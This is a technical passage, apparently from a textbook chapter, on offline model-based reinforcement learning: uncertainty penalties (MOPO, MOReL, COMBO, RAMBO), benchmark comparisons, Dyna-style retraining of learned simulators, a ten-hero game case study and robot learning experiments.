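Suppose the simulator evaluates two plans for moving the cup. It predicts a return of 100 with an uncertainty of 30 for a fast shove, and a return of 80 with an uncertainty of 5 for a series of slow pushes. If the program subtracts $\lambda$ points for each unit of uncertainty, the plans score $100 - 30\lambda$ and $80 - 5\lambda$. The scores are equal when $25\lambda = 20$, so the program switches from the shove to the slow pushes once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

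| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Fast shove | Slow pushes | Not moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | Fast shove |
| 0.5 | 85 | 77.5 | 0 | Fast shove |
| 0.8 | 76 | 76 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 0 | Slow pushes |
| 20 | −500 | −20 | 0 | Not moving |

Above a weight of 16, the arm does best by leaving the cup alone. The right weight also depends on the scale of the uncertainty estimate. If the estimates for both plans were half as large, the arm would switch from the shove to the slow pushes at a weight of 1.6. If the estimate for the shove were only 5, because the simulator's models all made the same mistake, no weight would make the arm choose the slow pushes.

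Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply this penalty at every imagined step. The policy trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $u$ the estimated uncertainty. The rest of the method largely follows MBPO.

The guarantee starts from the cost of a single mistake. When the simulator puts the cup in the wrong place, the imagined return changes by the difference in value between that place and the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $u$ of the probability can inflate the return by at most $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$. With $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty covers the worst case at every step, and no policy's penalised return exceeds its real return. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return then satisfies, for every other policy $\pi$,

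$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)$$

Here $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of uncertainty along the imagined rollouts of $\pi$. The factor of two arises because the penalty lowers the score of $\pi$, which the simulator may already have underestimated. The new policy should therefore do nearly as well as the policy that made the recordings, since the simulator is usually accurate in the states that policy visits.

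The guarantee requires $u$ to be at least as large as the true error everywhere, and nobody can check this without the real outcomes. It also calls for a very large weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weight is 99, so if the model may have misplaced 1% of the probability, the penalty is 0.99 points per step, when a step can earn at most 1. In practice, Yu, Thomas and colleagues tune the weight, and used values between 0.5 and 5 on their main benchmark. They set $u$ to the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts, and acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

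### Ending the rollout in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. An imagined rollout continues normally through known pairs. When it reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a large negative reward.

To set the threshold, the program trains four networks and computes the largest gap between any two of their predictions for every recorded transition. The threshold is the mean of these gaps plus $\beta$ standard deviations. If the recorded pushes have a mean gap of 0.9 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.3 millimetres, then $\beta = 5$ gives a threshold of 2.4 millimetres. The table compares this rule with MOPO's estimate in the four invented situations from the section on measuring error.

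| Situation | Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | Largest gap between models (MOReL) | MOReL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the table | 0.5 mm | 0.8 mm | Continues |
| Patchy damp surface | 5.0 mm | 0.8 mm | Continues |
| Fast shove, few recordings | 0.5 mm | 14 mm | Ends in HALT |
| Overhanging cup, no recorded falls | 0.5 mm | 0.8 mm | Continues |

In this example, MOPO would penalise the damp surface, where the outcome is random, and barely penalise the unfamiliar shove. Real networks usually do better because they tend to predict a larger spread where they are wrong. MOReL detects the shove, but neither method responds to the overhanging cup.

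MOReL's guarantee resembles the simulation lemma. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in the known region. If the simulator also has the right starting states, a policy's return in it exceeds the real return by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, this is about 2 points. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it is 198, nearly the full 200-point range of possible returns (−100 to 100), so the guarantee is almost useless.

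A second term bounds the policy's loss from staying in the known region. If the best policy first enters the unknown region after $T$ steps, this loss is at most $2\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 10 points for $T = 300$ and 121 for $T = 50$. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do much better, because the recordings don't contain the information it would need.

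Yu, Thomas and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's hard limit prevents. The reward after a rollout ends also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MOReL's construction but gives a reward of zero once a rollout has ended. Zero deters a policy only if it could expect to earn more by continuing. If the policy loses a point at every step until the cup arrives, it may score higher by ending the rollout early.

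Kidambi and colleagues tested their rule on simulated robots in MuJoCo. Without HALT, policies at first did about as well as several model-free methods, but on three of the four robots they could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, learning was stable, and the return in the learned simulator never substantially exceeded the return in MuJoCo, even though rollouts ran for up to 400 or 500 steps, compared with one or five on MOPO's main benchmark.

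### Lowering the value of imagined actions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, drop the uncertainty estimate, which tracked the true error poorly on two tasks they examined. Their method changes the value function instead. Training pushes values down for states and actions that are common in imagined rollouts, and up for those that are common in the recordings. In a simple setting where each state and action has its own table entry, every update gives

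$$Q(s,a) = \text{usual target} - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

where $\rho$ is the pair's share of the imagined data, $d$ its share of the recorded data and $d_f$ its share of the mixture used for training.

For example, suppose a fast shove makes up 10% of the imagined pushes and 1% of the recorded ones, and the mixture is half imagined and half recorded. The fraction is then $0.09/0.055 \approx 1.6$, so with $\beta = 5$ the update lowers the shove's value by about 8 points. It raises the value of a slow push that makes up 20% of the imagined pushes and 30% of the recorded ones by 2 points.

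The size of this correction depends only on how common a push is, so it is the same whether the simulator predicts the push perfectly or gets it completely wrong. COMBO therefore doesn't need an estimate of the simulator's error, but it also can't shrink the correction when the simulator is right about something new.

With a large enough $\beta$, the learned value averaged over the starting states is no higher than the real one, though the values at individual states can still be too high. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the new policy is very unlikely to fall short of the data-collecting policy by more than a certain amount. That amount grows with simulator error and gaps in the data, and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. They caution that the required $\beta$ may be quite large.

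### A simulator that works against the policy

Many simulators fit the same recordings. One that topples an overhanging cup fits recordings without falls just as well as one that keeps it upright. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the policy for the worst of these simulators:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat T \in \mathcal M}\; J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

$\mathcal M$ contains all simulators whose predictions are close, on average over the recorded data, to those of the best-fitting simulator. These simulators can predict anything where there is no recorded data.

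In practice, the program first fits a simulator in the ordinary way and then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on short imagined rollouts, and it adjusts the simulator to minimise

$$\lambda\,J_{\hat T}(\pi) - \mathbb E_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\big]$$

The first term makes outcomes that are bad for the policy more likely, while the second keeps the simulator close to the recordings. The first term has a weight of only 0.0003 in the experiments, so the simulator mostly follows the recordings where they exist.

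MOPO and MOReL don't penalize the overhanging cup because their models all predict that it stays up. COMBO can lower the overhang's estimated value if overhanging cups are more common in the imagined rollouts than in the recordings. RAMBO could, in principle, change its simulator to predict a fall, since no recording contradicts one. The simulator also predicts the reward, so it can predict a low reward for the overhang even if no recording shows a cup on the floor. This may not work in practice, because a neural network that has to predict upright cups four millimetres from the edge can't easily predict something completely different one millimetre past it. The same freedom also lets the simulator predict false dangers on an empty part of the table where the cup would be safe.

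If $\mathcal M$ contains the real environment, a policy's lowest predicted return across the simulators in $\mathcal M$ can't exceed its real return. A theorem from earlier work shows that, under its assumptions, this bound holds with high probability and the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose behaviour the recordings cover. The program only approximates this method. It takes gradient steps towards a worse simulator without finding the worst one, and it uses a fixed weight instead of a strict limit on how far the simulator may move.

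### Scores, and who chose the settings

All four papers report results on D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline training. The main comparison uses three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) with four datasets each. The recordings come from random actions, a partly trained policy, that policy's entire training run, or a mixture of partly trained and better policies. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert performance, so expert performance on all twelve datasets would total 1,200.

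| Method | Total of the scores in its own paper | Total in RAMBO's comparison | Basis for choosing the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO (2020) | 440 | 413 | Results in the real environment |
| MOReL (2020) | 773 | 773 | Results in the real environment |
| COMBO (2021) | 802 | 770 | The agent's value estimates |
| RAMBO (2022) | 826 | 826 | Results in the real environment |
| RAMBO, settings chosen offline | 786 | 786 | The agent's value estimates |

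CQL, a model-free method from 2020 that inspired COMBO's correction, reaches 767 in the same comparison. RAMBO without adversarial training reaches 694, so the adversarial step adds 132 points, an average of 11 per dataset.

The ranking is less certain than it looks from the totals. Rigter and colleagues report MOPO scores on individual datasets that are very different from those in the original paper. On HalfCheetah with the partly trained policy's data, MOPO's score rises from 42 to 70, while on Walker2D with the mixed data it falls from 45 to about 0. They used version 2 of the datasets, which may explain some of the changes. Their MOReL scores are identical to those that Kidambi and colleagues published two years earlier, so the methods in the table probably weren't all tested under the same conditions. The COMBO paper's count of best scores, nine of the 12 datasets, also leaves out plain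 imitation of the recordings, which narrowly beats COMBO on one of the nine.

Caution about the simulator didn't help much on AntMaze, a second group of tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. MOPO and MOReL scored zero in all six settings. RAMBO's scores totaled 67 and COMBO's totaled 138, while the best model-free method reached 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in simulators may be too aggressive and run into walls.

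The last column of the table matters most to an engineer with a physical machine. MOPO's developers tried two rollout lengths and two penalty weights with three random seeds each, and kept the combination with the best final performance. This required running 12 trained policies per dataset in the real environment. In MuJoCo, that takes some computer time. On a physical machine, it means letting 12 policies push real cups, including those trained with the weakest penalty, which are the most likely to have exploited the simulator. Kidambi and colleagues also set their method's parameters using trials in the real environment.

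Yu, Kumar and colleagues object that such trials contradict the main aim of offline training. COMBO instead tries a few settings and keeps the one that gives imagined actions the lowest values relative to recorded ones. The offline version of RAMBO chooses settings by the size and stability of its value estimates during training, and scores 41 points lower than the version tuned in the real environment. Both rules can detect obviously inflated values, but not a modest, stable value that rests on a false prediction, such as 80 points for a cup that hangs over the edge.

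Engineers can also combine these methods. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty, MOReL's early ending and COMBO's policy update as parts of a single framework. This makes it easier to test which part helps, but adds settings to choose. Wang and colleagues still name MOPO as the representative defence against errors in imagined rollouts.

### From simulated robots to physical ones

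The original tests of all four methods ran in simulation. Li, Krause and Hutter built RWM-U by adding a penalty for ensemble disagreement to the Robotic World Model, their simulator of a four-legged robot. In the title of their 2025 paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots*, they make a stronger claim than any in the four earlier papers. The work is fairly new, and a 2026 survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, lists it as a workshop paper.

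The penalty is also harder to tune here than in MOPO. The original Robotic World Model generates 100 imagined steps for each policy update, and uncertainty grows along the rollout, so a weight that works over five steps may be wrong over 100. Testing each weight on the real robot also takes time, and the robot can fall over.

For video simulators, training several models for an ensemble is expensive. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train one extra network to recognise unreliable video. They build on WoVR and its video simulator. The extra network reads eight generated frames, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It returns a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the program discounts the reward accordingly:

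$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

To train this network, Chen and colleagues had the simulator replay recorded actions and compared the generated frames with the real ones. They averaged four measures: image similarity, depth agreement, motion agreement, and picture quality. A low average means a high hallucination score.

Unlike MOPO's penalty, the discount can't make a success's reward negative. Policy training compares each rollout with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has two rollouts that fail and two that seem to succeed, with hallucination scores of $H = 0.1$ and $H = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.97 and 0.73. The average is about 0.43, so training still encourages the success with $H = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 1$, the rewards are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.25, and training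 discourages it. If both successes have the same hallucination score, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount, however high that score is.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three groups of LIBERO's simulated tasks, starting from a policy with one demonstration per task.

| Method | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
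| WoVR, simulator trained once | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Training in the simulator without the hallucination score accounts for most of the improvement over the starting policy. Adding the score raises average success by 2.8 points but lowers success on the Goal tasks by 2.4 points. With $\alpha = 1$, success on the Goal tasks rises to 66.2%, but the researchers again found the best weight by testing policies in the environment. The paper is inconsistent about whether $\alpha$ was tuned for each group, though the lower Goal result matches a fixed value of 0.3.

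Chen and colleagues also tried two tasks on a physical G1 robot, putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. In 40 attempts each, the starting policy succeeded 27 times, WoVR 29 times and HaWMPO 32 times. The difference of three between HaWMPO and WoVR could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The hand-designed measures are the method's main weakness. People labelled 50 generated clips, and the network correctly ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one in 94% of comparisons. Picture quality alone gave the correct ranking in only 31%, worse than guessing, yet it makes up a quarter of the training target. None of the four measures directly checks whether the gripper is holding the object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss some kinds of hallucination and that they tested mainly short tasks.

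### The price of caution

A penalty for unreliable predictions also suppresses behaviour that is merely unfamiliar. If every recorded push is slow, a policy trained with the penalty will keep pushing slowly, even when a quick shove would put the cup where the person wants it. How much this reduces performance depends on the task, and sometimes the penalty makes new behaviour possible.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues showed both effects with recordings of a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead. They recalculated the rewards to favor running at an angle instead, and trained new policies on the same kind of data.

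| Angle | Average recorded return | Best recorded return | Return with MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

At 30 degrees, MOPO did better than any recorded run, while the same method without the penalty scored only 19. At 60 degrees, MOPO did no better than the average recording. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty held the policy back or the simulator was simply too inaccurate that far from its data.

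In other tests, caution made little difference. On HalfCheetah, using data recorded throughout a policy's training, MOPO scored 6,406 with its penalty and 6,409 without it. A penalty based on the simulator's true error, which is known only in a benchmark, raised the score to 6,984, so MOPO loses some performance by penalising the wrong predictions. Rigter and colleagues similarly found that RAMBO did best on some datasets without adversarial training. Some of the benefit of penalties may also be unrelated to simulator error, since they can hide the edge-of-reach problem.

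Avoiding unreliable predictions also doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids harm. Suppose the recordings contain thousands of steady pushes and no sudden stops, and a person reaches for the cup while the arm is moving. The penalty discourages a sudden stop because it is unfamiliar, so the policy may finish the push instead. To make the arm stop reliably, the engineer has to record examples of sudden stops or add a separate controller that can override the policy and stop the arm.

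## Retraining the simulator on the policy's real experience

A penalty for doubtful predictions steers the policy away from the simulator's errors but doesn't correct them. Correcting them requires recordings from the states where the simulator is wrong, and a policy trained in that simulator tends to reach those states. An engineer can therefore run the policy on the real table, add the results to her recordings, refit the simulator and train the policy again. MBPO works this way in MuJoCo, where a failed attempt does no harm.

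### Dyna

The loop goes back to Dyna, a design from 1990 in which real and imagined experience pass through the same learning rule:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates its simulator with this transition.
3. It updates its policy and value estimates with the same transition.
4. It repeats step 3 with $k$ transitions that the simulator predicts, then returns to step 1.

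In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent usually took the shortest path by its fourth trip to the goal. It learned much more slowly without imagined steps.

Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned simulators as "ofttimes incorrect". He made them incorrect by changing the maze after the agent had learned it. In one experiment, he blocked the short path with a barrier and opened a longer path. The simulator still predicted that the short path was open, so the agent kept running into the barrier, and each collision gave it a transition that contradicted the simulator. Two of the three versions of Dyna found the longer path after about 800 steps, while the third earned almost no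 further reward.

In the other experiment, a shortcut opened and the old path stayed open. The simulator still predicted a wall where the shortcut was, so the agent had no reason to go there and discover the error. The only version that found the shortcut gave each action a bonus that grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it. The bonus made the agent slightly less efficient, because it kept making detours to check things that hadn't changed.

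Retraining the simulator on the policy's real experience corrects optimistic errors, because the policy visits the states the simulator overrates and collects the missing data there. Pessimistic errors can last indefinitely, because the policy avoids the states where it would collect the data to correct them.

### Half the data from the policy, half from elsewhere

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which data the loop should collect. They start with an engineer who collects data only once, from some source $\nu$ such as a human demonstrator. She fits a simulator with an average error of $\varepsilon$ on these data and trains a policy $\hat\pi$ in it. Here the error in each state is the total difference between the predicted and the real probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy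 in the simulator, then for any other policy $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - \frac{c_{\hat\pi} + c_\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $c_\pi$ measures how well the data cover a policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency under $\nu$. If a certain push near the edge makes up 1% of the recordings and half of the new policy's pushes, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 50. If the recordings don't contain that push, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is infinite and the guarantee is useless. The engineer can't prevent this by choosing $\nu$ well, because she doesn't know in advance what the trained policy will do.

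Ross and Bagnell remove $c_{\hat\pi}$ by collecting data in rounds. In each round, half of the new transitions come from the current policy and half from $\nu$. The engineer refits the simulator to everything collected so far and trains the next policy in it. The guarantee becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - c_\pi\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is now the best policy from all the rounds and $\varepsilon$ the average error over them.

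The proof uses the simulation lemma, which states that a policy's simulated return differs from its real return by at most $\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$ times the simulator's average error in the states that policy visits. Let $E_{\hat\pi}$ be the simulator's average error on the current policy's half of the data and $E_\nu$ its average error on the other half, so that $\varepsilon = (E_{\hat\pi} + E_\nu)/2$. The average error in the lemma is $E_{\hat\pi}$ for the current policy and at most $c_\pi E_\nu$ for the policy $\pi$. Since $c_\pi \ge 1$, their sum is at most $2c_\pi\varepsilon$, which gives the bound.

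The half of the data from $\nu$ prevents the problem of the undiscovered shortcut. If all the data came from the current policy, the simulator could be very wrong about a better policy, and nothing would reveal the error. Ross and Bagnell also explain why the split should be even. A simulator too simple to fit all its data will fit the larger part better than the smaller part, so it might predict poorly on a few demonstrations mixed with thousands of the policy's own transitions.

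Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle a point with its nose facing inwards. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, which their linear simulators could not represent. Mixed data led to good policies with all three choices of $\nu$, while collecting data only once led to a good hovering policy with just one. An earlier method used expert demonstrations in the first round and only the policy's own data after that. It improved at first but then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of demonstrations in later rounds.

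The guarantee doesn't require a perfect simulator, but it does require several other things:

- Some simulator of the chosen type must have a low error on all the collected data.
- Over many rounds, the fitting procedure must do about as well as the best single simulator would have done in hindsight. Procedures with this property exist for many simple models, but not in general for neural networks.
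- The program must find a nearly optimal policy in each simulator.
- The data from $\nu$ must cover what a good policy does.

The guarantee also applies to the best policy of the series, or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. To find the best one, the engineer has to test them all on the real machine. The bound is as loose as that of the simulation lemma. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_\pi = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it allows the new policy to be 198 points worse than $\pi$, although no return exceeds 100. The theorem also gives no bound on the damage that the early policies do while collecting data.

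### A ten-hero game

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) ran the loop on a much larger problem and recorded in detail where it went wrong. The real environment was a computer game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and then the main building. The game has 206 units, including computer-controlled fighters and neutral creatures, and lasts up to 6,000 time steps. One policy controlled all five heroes on a team and played against the game's built-in policy.

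The simulator predicted the state of every unit, and the policy trained only on its imagined rollouts, which were 1,400 steps long. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) puts the reasonable maximum for a similar kind of simulator at around 15 to 20 steps. Kieto had trained this simulator on its own predictions over spans of up to 4,096 steps. Hand-coded rules also created new units on schedule, which may have kept long rollouts from drifting even further.

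At first, the policy won no real games. Longer rollouts with a reward for winning brought its first victories. The simulator gave heroes too much experience (the points that make them stronger), so Kieto halved the reward for experience and added rewards for attacking towers. The largest gain followed, with the policy winning 33.7% of its games as Radiant.

The loop started from this policy and ran four programs at once. One kept retraining the simulator, drawing a quarter of each batch from the policy's hundred latest games. Another trained the policy in the newest simulator. A third played real games to collect data, and a fourth tested every new policy in 60 real games per side.

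#### Collapses that no measure in the simulator tracked

In two runs, the policy improved to about 30 wins in 60 radiant games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. The program reset it to an earlier version, and it collapsed again, nine times in all. A lower learning rate made each update smaller but didn't delay the collapse.

During one such collapse, Kieto compared the real wins with several quantities.

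| Quantity | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined tower falls | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

Real kills and real deaths fell together because the policy was learning to avoid fights. This paid off in the simulator, where a hero that stayed out of fights avoided the penalty for dying and still collected too much experience, but in the real game it let the clock run out.

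Kieto concludes that exploitation cannot be detected from inside the simulator. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the measures did not include ensemble disagreement, which other researchers use to detect exploitation. Still, an engineer who watched only the imagined reward would have had no warning.

An anchor stopped the collapses. This is a copy of the policy with the best real results so far, and training penalises the new policy for acting differently from it. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

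$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{anchor}}(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

If the anchor chooses between two actions with even odds, a new policy that chooses them 60:40 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that chooses them 90:10 has a divergence of 0.51, so the anchor restrains large changes much more than small ones. A new policy replaced the anchor only if it won at least nine more of 300 real games on fresh random seeds. In a comparison with one run per setting, removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while the anchor prevented it. With the anchor in place and the penalty for dying removed, the loop ran for 69 updates without a reset.

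#### What retraining repaired

To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto recorded 100 new games played by the final policy and replayed their actions in simulators from different stages of the project. The errors in the table are for predictions 200 steps ahead.

| Simulator | Predicted tower falls per real fall | Share of predicted falls that happened | Hero position error (cells) | Tower health error |
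|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1.79 | 29% | 22.8 | 87.0 |
| After one round | 1.27 | 40% | 13.6 | 64.0 |
| After continuous retraining | 1.16 | 52% | 9.7 | 42.7 |
| Forecast that nothing changes | – | – | 28.5 | 48.8 |

The original simulator predicted the right number of tower falls on the games it had learned from, but 79% too many on the policy's games, an error that favoured the policy. Its forecasts of tower health on the policy's games were also worse than assuming no change. Retraining corrected most of these errors, although even the last simulator's forecasts of tower health were only slightly better than assuming no change.

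In a separate experiment, Kieto froze the original simulator and a retrained one, then trained policies in each from the same starting policy, with the same method and two random seeds. Policies from the original simulator won 49.0% of their real radiant games, slightly less than the starting policy, while those from the retrained simulator won 58.2%. The difference of 9.2 points has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 14.7. That interval reflects chance variation across the 600 games per simulator but very little of the variation between training runs, because there were only two runs per simulator.

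The final policy won 421 of 600 radiant games (70.2%) on seeds that Kieto had not used for any decision. Selection inflates scores even in real tests. The policy from before the loop had won 45% of the games used to select it, but only 34% of the games not used for any decision.

#### Habits that followed the simulator's weaknesses

Kieto also checked how often the retrained simulator predicted particular events within four steps of the right moment, and compared this with the policy's play. The opponent's figures come from games it played as Radiant.

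| Event | Imagined events per real one | Share of real events predicted | Policy in real games | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower falls | 1.06 | 35% | Destroys 10 towers per game | 6 |
| Hero deaths | 0.42 | 20% | 3.3 deaths per kill | 0.8 |
| Stuns | 0.17 | 0% | 7% of kills follow a stun | 26% |
| Heals | 0.91 | 3% | Each heal reaches 0.13 allies | 0.83 |

The policy was good at destroying towers, which the simulator represented fairly well. It rarely used a stun to set up a kill, and stuns rarely occurred in the simulator. Its heroes took too many risks, and heroes in the simulator survived fights that would have killed them in the game. The five heroes rarely fought as a group, and won by slowly wearing the opponent down across the map.

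This pattern makes sense because a policy can't learn the benefit of an action whose effect the simulator leaves out. But the rewards could explain part of it. The policy earned extra reward for attacking towers, and in the last stage it wasn't penalized for dying. The missing penalty can't be the whole reason for its recklessness, because the policy from before the loop was penalized for dying and died even more often per kill. Kieto calls the link between the simulator's errors and the policy's habits an inference, and proposes testing it directly by improving the simulator's stuns and deaths and seeing whether those habits change. One observation that doesn't fit the link is that the simulator produced twice as many ability uses as the real game, yet the policy used its abilities at a normal rate.

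#### How far the result reaches

The study has one author, and each version of the loop ran only once. Kieto's policy won none of its 600 games as dire. When the game's own policy played against itself, it also never won as dire, but it won every game as radiant and took less than half as long as Kieto's policy. The 70.2% therefore shows that training in imagination carried over to the real game, but not that it produced a strong player. The simulator also relied on the hand-coded rules, so the loop did not have to learn everything.

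For someone with a physical machine, the most serious limit is the number of real games. The project used about 46,000, mostly to choose between policies. These games total about 0.2 billion time steps, compared with 0.5 billion imagined ones. A robot arm that receives ten commands a second would have to move continuously for more than seven months to complete 0.2 billion steps.

### Robots that learned in hours

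Physical robots have learned with far less data on simpler tasks. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on four robots without a hand-built simulator or demonstrations. Each robot collected data while a second program kept retraining the learned simulator and trained the policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps.

A four-legged robot that started on its back rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. In the same time, soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, only learned to roll over. The researchers then began to push the walking robot with a pole, and in ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes or get up quickly after hard ones. The learning curve shows a single run, so it's unclear how reliably the robot would learn to walk in an hour.

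Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins from camera images. One reached 2.5 objects a minute after eight hours, and the other reached 3.1 after ten hours, a rate comparable to that of a person steering the arm. Model-free methods learned only to pick up an object and drop it in the same bin. A small wheeled robot learned to drive to a fixed goal in two hours, but a model-free method did about as well on that task.

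The arm that learned in ten hours had trained after sunset. At sunrise, strong light fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. The loop corrected this too, but it took about five hours, during which the arm kept working with a policy that no longer suited the lighting.

More recent studies start with policies and video simulators already trained on large collections of robot recordings. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm for five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping nuts into a bowl. In each of two rounds, the policy made 50 real attempts at each kind of task. The researchers retrained the simulator on these attempts, used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task, and trained the policy to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

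Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Imitating only the successful real attempts also helped a good deal, and adding imagined ones raised success by another 11.6 points. The two rounds took 500 real attempts. If each lasted 20 seconds, the length of the paper's longest imagined rollouts, the robot would have moved for just under three hours, not counting the time people spent putting objects back.

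Guo and colleagues also show why the policy's own failures are valuable data. They replayed 50 recorded interactions with objects, 20 of which had failed. A simulator retrained only on expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures. Adding the policy's attempts to the training data reduced that to one, but the simulator then wrongly predicted failure in four of the 30 real successes, up from two.

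In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected attempts that almost succeeded, because video simulators often show these as successes. They retrained their simulator on roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses per task. After one round of training in the simulator, a real robot arm's success rate rose by 23.4 percentage points for placing a cup and 13.3 points for pushing a cube. A second round, with a simulator retrained on the improved policy's attempts, raised the total gains to 36.7 and 26.6 points. These figures are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 attempts per task. If so, the second round added four successes on each task, which could easily be due to chance. The simulator's predicted reward for pushing the cube was also still wrong in 22% of test cases.

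The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists both studies along with WoVR, whose second round of simulator training also used data from the improved policy. All of these robots handled light objects in a laboratory, where a failed attempt usually required only some tidying up.

### The correction comes after the mistake

Retraining corrects an optimistic error only after the policy has acted on it. If the simulator extends the tabletop past its real edge, for example, the policy has to push a real cup off the table before retraining can correct the error. One fall may not be enough, because a single transition among thousands barely changes a neural network. Each round of retraining can also lead to a new kind of accident, because the policy may exploit another flaw in the new simulator.

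A round without accidents doesn't prove that the error is gone. If a policy drops the cup in one attempt out of a hundred, there is a 61% chance that 50 attempts include no drops. The engineer would then retrain the simulator on 50 successes, which would reinforce its prediction that the cup won't fall.

The ten-hero game could restart after every defeat. Engineers can't let a machine that carries people or heavy loads fail repeatedly to collect data, so they have to get data on its failures another way or rely less on the simulator.

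### Collecting the data with less risk

The simplest precaution is to change the policy only slightly each time. A policy that acts almost like its predecessor mostly visits states that the recordings already cover. Kieto's anchor limits the changes directly, and imitating the policy's own successes, as in Guo and colleagues' method, has a similar effect. But the changes may have to be very small. If a new policy departs from the old one with a probability of 1% at each step, up to 63% of 100-step attempts will contain at least one departure. At 0.1%, the figure is still about 10%. Near the edge of the table, one different push can drop the cup. Small changes also make progress slow, and a policy that learns only from its own successes can't learn a skill that it never shows.

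A person can control the robot in place of the policy to record the dangerous cases. Liu and colleagues obtained some of their real near misses by having people steer the robot arm. In the cup example, someone could steer the arm to push a plastic cup over the edge 50 times, with a cushion on the floor. The simulator would then learn about the fall from the recordings before any policy trained in it. These recordings can also supply the half of the data that doesn't come from the policy. But they cover only the failures that someone thought of, and a plastic cup may slide and tip differently from a full glass.

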